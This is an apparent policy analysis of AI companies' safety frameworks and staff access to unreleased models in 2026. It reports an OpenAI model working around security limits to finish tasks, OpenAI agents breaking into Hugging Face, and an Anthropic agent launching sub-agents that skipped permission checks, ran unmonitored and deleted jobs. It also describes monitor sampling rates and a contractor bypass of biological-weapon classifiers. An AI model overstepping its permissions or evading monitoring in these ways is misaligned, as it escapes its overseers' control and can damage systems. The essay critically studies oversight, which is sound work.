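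OpenAI and Google haven't matched this in their frameworks. OpenAI says it will work with third parties on capability tests when it judges that a deployment warrants them and they are available and feasible. Both companies have gone further in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 for the first cross-company assessment of internal-deployment risk. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

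What outsiders find depends heavily on how much access they have. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have discovered by reading a Risk Report.

### The yearly check on procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review doesn't cover outcomes. It should catch a Risk Report that came out two months late or a reviewer the Trust never approved. It probably wouldn't catch the engineers who skipped approvals, because that control is part of the ASL-3 protections and isn't clearly one of the policy's own procedures. Anthropic hasn't promised to publish the result.

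Anthropic's review of its first policy shows the kind of failing such a check finds. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. It judged that these failings posed minimal risk. It also extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company extended a deadline because it was too short or because it was inconvenient.

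Other companies promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that seven of the twelve companies with frameworks scored zero on internal audit involvement.

### What an employee could report

An employee is most likely to notice the missing approvals, because the engineers' colleagues would know that nobody had asked them to approve anything. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Since early 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which helps an engineer who isn't sure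 that the rule applies.

If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public. An employee who disagreed with a decision not to tell the public could speak out, since Anthropic has promised that its non-disparagement clauses won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. But staff must still keep confidential information secret, and the exact state of a company's weight security is likely to be confidential.

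Staff also act as a check on the redactions. Anthropic openly relies on this check in its rule on external review, noting that many employees will see the unredacted Risk Report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed that group to at least 200 people, and the rest of its regular-clearance staff have since received a version with minimal redactions.

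Access provisions are meant to limit how many people know sensitive facts, but the most sensitive facts about security are also the ones outsiders would most want an employee to check. Anthropic chooses which employees are readers, and must choose at least 200. If it picked 200 managers and security staff, the readers best placed to spot a misleading redaction would also be those most closely involved in the decisions. Anthropic could easily reduce this worry by reserving some places for staff from unrelated teams or letting employees elect a few of the readers.

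OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets staff report suspected breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. OpenAI hasn't set a minimum number of people who must see the full text. Google's framework has no separate channel for reporting that the company has broken it.

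### Grades and surveys

Several outside organisations grade the companies. The most detailed study of the frameworks themselves came from SaferAI, a research organisation, in December 2025. Its researchers based 65 weighted criteria on risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, and supported each score with quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

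Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the assessment | Best existing practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
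| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Governance has the widest gap, and it matters most for whether anyone would discover a broken access promise. It should also be the easiest area to improve, because a company can copy another's audit committee without solving a research problem. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI and Google weren't among the companies the researchers credited.

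Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and it is often unclear who can veto those decisions. The study concluded that the frameworks work better for companies' own planning than for holding the companies to account.

The researchers measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore score well with excellent written rules that it ignores, or get little credit for strict access controls that it hasn't published. Anthropic's 34% score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The security part of the assessment mainly covers measures to stop models from being stolen or copying themselves out. None of the study's main findings is about how many staff may use an unreleased model, so its scores are indirect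 evidence on that question.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers more of what companies do in its AI Safety Index, which had 33 indicators in six areas when SaferAI's researchers described it. The institute also sends the companies a questionnaire, which lets it ask directly whether they test a model before their own staff start using it. The frameworks often leave this unclear. But the companies report on themselves and can skip questions they dislike. In summer 2026, over a year after OpenAI adopted its current framework, the institute advised the company to evaluate internal deployments before broad use.

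### The facts that are missing

Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about models that do privileged work inside the company, such as research, engineering, evaluation or generating training data. The list includes publicly available models, because a released model may have far more permissions inside the company than outside it. It covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The items below are the most relevant to staff access.

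| What an outsider would want to know | Nearest thing the main companies have published |
|---|---|
| Roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and what tiers of access exist | No figures in any of the main frameworks |
| Which internal uses the company prohibits | Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy to the industry |
| What rules apply to staff, and how they report incidents | Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting policies |
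| What proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Anthropic's August Risk Report covers code review, among its safeguards |
| Which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it will respond | Accounts of monitoring from Anthropic and OpenAI |

The first row is the most important for judging an access provision, and a company could fill it in with one sentence. Charnock and colleagues think such figures would help outsiders assess insider risk and see how concentrated control over powerful systems is. But the figures are not among the four disclosures they would prioritise, which cover monitoring, how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and human review of the training pipeline. They chose those four because they think each offers significant benefit with little burden or risk to the company, which also seems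 true of a rounded headcount.

They would give only regulators and trusted outside evaluators details such as which employees can use internal models, and would give the public a summary. They propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and otherwise every 90 days.

Publishing more would not by itself prove that a company had kept its word. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could embarrass the company later or help a regulator. That risk discourages false numbers, which someone may later compare with the logs, more than vague statements such as "access is limited", which nobody can show to be false.

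### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A company can also drop a commitment by rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a distinction between what it plans to do itself and what it recommends to the industry.

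Anthropic gave other reasons besides the problem of competitors who carry on regardless. It had found that tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but they had moved slowly.

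Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels in its policy. It gave the example of RAND's top security level, which RAND thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

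Anthropic deserves credit for saying openly that it was giving something up, because a company that quietly weakens a definition can claim an unbroken record. Its reasons are better for some promises than for others. On its own, it can't stop the most capable states from stealing its weights, but it doesn't need a competitor's cooperation to decide which of its employees may use a helpful-only model. In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed the rule that applied deployment safeguards to its own staff, and the collective action argument doesn't explain why.

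The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy strengthens this objection. He writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies copy it. If a practice is valuable partly because it attracts recruits, withdrawing it after they join harms them and gives the next candidate a reason to trust Anthropic's current promises less.

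Amodei would reply that Anthropic's influence depends on staying near the front. He argues that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The last claim is a personal assurance that outsiders can't test in advance.

Anthropic's board must consult the Trust on any change to the policy, but the Trust can't veto one. Anthropic publishes a changelog, and for smaller revisions such as 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 it also posts a marked-up comparison with the previous text. It listed no comparison for version 3.0, which changed almost everything. SaferAI's researchers argue that outsiders need a record of changes and the reasons for them to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening, and Anthropic does better than most by that standard. At OpenAI,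 the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, then leadership decides, as it does for deployments. Google doesn't name the body that gives approvals under its framework, so it is hard to know who would have to agree to a looser one.

### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI can loosen its safeguards without rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which already allows it to do so in response to a less careful competitor. Anthropic also has rules that depend on competitors, but those rules can only make it stricter.

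| Clause | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adjustment | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
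| Careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall level of protection, and delays if necessary |
| One better safeguard | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

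OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unsafe release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That makes sense for public products, since someone OpenAI refuses can go to the competitor. But it makes little sense for staff access, because a dishonest engineer at OpenAI is just as dangerous when a competitor lets all its employees use a dangerous model. The clause refers to safeguards in general, so OpenAI could in principle relax its security controls too. It would help if the company excluded them from the clause.

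SaferAI's researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's framework requires it to stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to, which slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. If company A has ten safeguards and company B has six, A may drop to seven. If B then drops to four, A may drop to five. OpenAI must also acknowledge each adjustment publicly and share information showing that it is still more protective, which should at least make the decline visible.

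Anthropic's two rules on delay leave a large gap. The first applies only if Anthropic is alone in the lead, and the second only if its competitors are all careful. If three companies have highly capable models and one of Anthropic's competitors isn't careful, neither rule applies. This is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the rules don't cover, which is weaker than a promise. Its November announcement about the research threshold suggests that it may soon have a highly capable model, if it doesn't already, but the first rule wouldn't require anything until Anthropic also had clear evidence about its competitors.

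The clause on better safeguards could in theory tighten limits on staff access. If Google limited access to its most dangerous weights to 40 people, and Anthropic could do the same cheaply, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to follow. But it would need strong evidence of what Google had done, and no company publishes the number of people with access. Secrecy about access therefore also weakens the only rule that would spread good practice between companies.

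### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A promise can also weaken without a change in wording if the company reorganises the people who carry it out. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

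*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the team's responsibilities had moved to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's article now opens with this denial and an admission that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

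The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ over whether the leaders for separate subjects still form a team. OpenAI's version is more reassuring, because a single head of safety could still compare risks across subjects. Those comparisons matter for unreleased models, since a model's hacking ability affects whether the company can rely on the monitors that watch its research. If the Financial Times is right, nobody below the Safety Advisory Group may be responsible for noticing such connections.

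OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the Safety Advisory Group must consider, but outsiders can't tell whether the Capabilities Reports the group receives have become better or worse since July. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing who writes the reports and who can insist on a slower study before staff start using a model.

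## Three cases from 2026 in which access was restricted or failed

Most of what outsiders know about how companies apply these rules comes from the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two occasions when it restricted internal use of unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 contractors had used its models for almost a year without a protection that should have been on. The accounts are unusually frank, but they cover only what each company noticed and chose to publish.

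### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. The model sometimes worked around security limits to finish a task, a tendency that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

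OpenAI described the episode on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access. It didn't disclose when the pause happened, how long it lasted, how many employees it affected or who made the decision.

OpenAI gave more detail about what it changed in between. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect evidence, since the model doesn't always repeat the same action.

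The monitor can stop a session and alert the employee who started it, who then reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This works well when the employee is honest and the model has misbehaved, but it offers much less protection against an employee who wanted the model to do what it did.

OpenAI restored only limited access, but it didn't say whether the limit was tighter than before.

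OpenAI's account doesn't cite any framework as the reason for the pause, and the Preparedness Framework probably didn't require it. Its misalignment safeguards for internal use apply to models with High cyber ability in a "large-scale" deployment, and OpenAI had deliberately kept this deployment small. Long-range autonomy, which made the model hard to control, is only in the framework's second tier. The Frontier Governance Framework fits better, because getting around oversight is the one internal risk it covers "in some cases". But OpenAI published it on 28 May, perhaps after the pause had begun, and it lets internal use continue if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable.

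OpenAI therefore did more than its published rules required. But those rules don't require it to do so again, or specify for staff what kind of behaviour should lead to a pause. A rule that begins at "large-scale" use also doesn't cover the cautious early stage, when OpenAI found the problem.

### What OpenAI stopped for Astra

OpenAI had already cut back its research before it reached any conclusion about Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters when they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether that work could resume.

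On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert judgement and its own tests. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

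The company paused all internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, limits on the model's tools and network connections, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restored |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy |
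| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Still had a significant number of Astra jobs paused, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Still held back some smaller experimental training runs |

The pause applied to kinds of work, and OpenAI named no group of employees who lost access. Researchers could continue experiments in compliant environments, but experiments on older infrastructure had to wait. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so staff doing that work probably regained access to Astra sooner. Restricting access by environment suits a model that might attack other systems, because the restriction depends on what the model could reach. It offers less protection against someone who uses a compliant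 environment for a bad purpose.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also changed its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", meaning permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. The gain could be large, as in the earlier example of 200 engineers with four-hour permissions. OpenAI didn't say how much it had reduced these privileges, whether they belonged to people or software, or what replaced them. Even so, this was the closest it came in August to the least-privilege clause in the Preparedness Framework's appendix.

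OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which left some work with tools unmonitored. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including in ordinary internal use.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. If 10,000 chips were running Astra with tools, the monitors would need about 2,000 more. Monitoring would take a smaller share of the company's total computing power, because the estimate leaves out everything OpenAI doesn't monitor. A model that every employee can run also needs more monitoring than one with fifty users, which is a practical reason to keep access narrow even in a company that prefers monitoring.

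### Whether OpenAI had to halt

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI was right under the Preparedness Framework to act before the confirmation, because a forecast is enough to trigger the requirements.

OpenAI's compliance with the rule on halting is less clear. The framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework requires a halt, and some Astra training and evaluations didn't have to stop because they met the new controls.

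How long OpenAI had a duty to halt development of Astra depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. If a list of controls is enough, the duty lasted less than a day, because OpenAI supplied a list in the same announcement in which it raised the alarm. In that case the company did more than the rule required, since it held work back until the controls were in place, when it only had to write them down. If the rule calls for a standard detailed enough to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient, OpenAI hadn't published one on 7 August, and it should have stopped developing Astra altogether unless it had one internally.

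The lenient reading fits the wording better. It also makes the strictest rule in the framework very easy to satisfy.

OpenAI came closer to a standard in its September announcement. It wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must address severe harm both from malicious users and from the model's own unauthorised actions. It noted that the danger from the model's own actions exists during internal development as well as after release. It did not note the same about malicious users, although an engineer working with Astra in early August would have had fewer safeguards to overcome than a customer in September.

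In its September announcement, OpenAI set out who outside the company could use the most dangerous abilities. A small group of testers would get advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by people admitted through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, attributed the limit to concerns about hacking. OpenAI published no comparable list of tiers for its own staff.

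The announcements also don't show who made the decisions. OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the leadership it advises in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, so readers can't tell whether it followed the procedure as written.

### The framework OpenAI said it would rewrite

Most of the August controls go beyond the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced that the framework would change. In its 18 August post, OpenAI called for a broader approach that would combine the new safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which models work. It also intends to involve outside organisations. According to Axios, OpenAI said the measures were part of a wider tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

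The emphasis on environments could improve the rules on staff access. Most requirements in the current text depend on a model's abilities and whether the company deploys it, while the August controls depend on where the model runs and what it can access. A rule could, for example, bar anyone from running a model of a certain ability with tools unless a monitor is active. Such a rule would be specific and would apply in both research clusters and staff chat programs.

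Until OpenAI writes such rules into its framework, it can relax them without the Safety Advisory Group review that framework changes go through. By early December, three and a half months after the announcement, it had described its newer practices in the November document but had not published a replacement framework. It had also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the old one. There is a case for waiting, since OpenAI's monitoring changed several times during the autumn and a text fixed in August might soon have been out of date. But OpenAI has meanwhile been handling its first Critical model under rules it considers inadequate for future models.

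### Anthropic's contractors

The access problem described in Anthropic's August Risk Report lasted much longer than OpenAI's restrictions. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models, rate the answers and test the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026.

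About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic now thinks that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat models, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, someone who tries to draw dangerous answers out of a model.

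The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so the gap left no evidence that would lead a reviewer to it.

The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic found the setting. In the same month, an outsider told the company about another problem on the same platforms, and investigating that problem may have exposed the wider gap. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody accessed the model weights or customer data.

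Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people had sent for misuse of the wider gap. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations picked at random. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

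This is reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because dangerous questions were part of their job and wouldn't have stood out. If one of the 378 conversations belonged to someone who had taken the job to get the answers, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. Anthropic also argues that help with a biological weapon would take sustained work over weeks and that most of these conversations were short. That makes serious harm unlikely, but the sample is still small.

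In this case, Anthropic's written rule was stricter than its practice. For most of the eleven months, its earlier rule covering both employees and customers was in force. That rule allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave the same assurance. The contractors were neither employees nor customers, but it would be strange to read a rule that covers both groups as excluding contractors. On any reasonable interpretation, Anthropic hadn't met this condition, because the vetting was poor and the setting had disabled part of the monitoring.

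The consequences were modest. Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because the assessment had left out the platforms. The February report, published while the gap was still open, included a section on access controls among the safeguards for Anthropic's ASL-3 models. California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk might not apply, because it exempts statements made in good faith. The public learned of the problem about four months after Anthropic had fixed it.

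Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, and the admission is more useful than the revised rating.

### How much of its own staff's use Anthropic monitors

The August report also describes a failure involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to check. It says controls it has since added would very likely have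 stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Where monitoring does apply, it often reads only a sample.

| Internal traffic | Share that Anthropic's automated monitors read |
|---|---|
| Output, with its reasoning, from common agent software | All of it, but without the prompts |
| Other output that includes reasoning and involves tools | 5%, without the prompts |
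| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25%, with the prompts |
| Other internal traffic that involves tools | 0.2%, with the prompts |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

At these rates, most of the monitoring effort goes to agents that can do damage. Researchers manually check about 50 suspicious cases a week. The rates are very low for ordinary conversation. The contractor in the earlier example asks an unreleased model forty questions about a virus without using tools, so her questions would fall in the last row. If the monitors picked each exchange independently, the chance of their reading any of the forty would be 1 − 0.9998⁴⁰, or about 0.8%. Other safeguards might stop her, such as the classifiers if they were running, but this monitoring almost certainly wouldn't.

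Anthropic is still far from its "eyes on everything" target. Because the target is a goal and covers only critical development work, monitoring only a sample does not break a promise. But it is currently a poor replacement for the earlier rule that applied safeguards to employees.

It is harder to measure how far practice differs from written policy for the weights. The August report lists ten security controls, including two-party approval for access and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which. It also confirms in the report that the ASL-3 protections still don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

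### How Mythos Preview reached staff

Anthropic had taken some care in giving its own employees access to Mythos Preview, the model that the contractors reached through the stolen key. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs of strong abilities during training worried the company. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment before opening an early version to wide internal use. The review was meant to make sure that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect.

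Testing then showed a large jump in the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, so Anthropic offered the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says in the system card that its policy did not require it to withhold general release. Version 3.0 of the policy didn't require staff to wait for a review either, so Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview, like OpenAI's pause of its long-running model, went beyond the published rules.

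Within Anthropic, the stages of access were short, and the last one gave staff broad access. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model widely for research, model training and security, in some settings without frequent human involvement. Anthropic did not let the model manage access controls, a sensible limit because a model that could grant permissions could undo the other limits. While developing the model, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes. It judged them minor for a model at that level, but said the same rigour would not be enough for much more capable models.

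The contrast with the contractors suggests why a company's practice can be both stricter and looser than its written framework. Anthropic decided to make staff wait a day, and OpenAI decided to pause the long-running model, but nobody seems to have decided that 50,000 contractors should work without classifiers. A company can go beyond its rules when it notices a danger, yet break them for eleven months because nobody checks a setting. More ambitious wording would not have prevented that, but a routine check of which groups were bypassing the classifiers might have.

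Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed a newer model in internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't intend to release it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Model 2 hasn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Staff are therefore using a more capable model that has had less testing than the ones customers get, which the policy allows.

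Anthropic also let a copy of Mythos 5 search its internal messages, documents and code to check the draft report for omissions. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the model's criticisms. One was that the company had redacted an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. No outside reviewer did this check, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not ask for an external review. thezvi thinks the Trust should ask for one next time. A reviewer could start with the contractor gap by asking for a list of everyone who can still use the models with the classifiers switched off.
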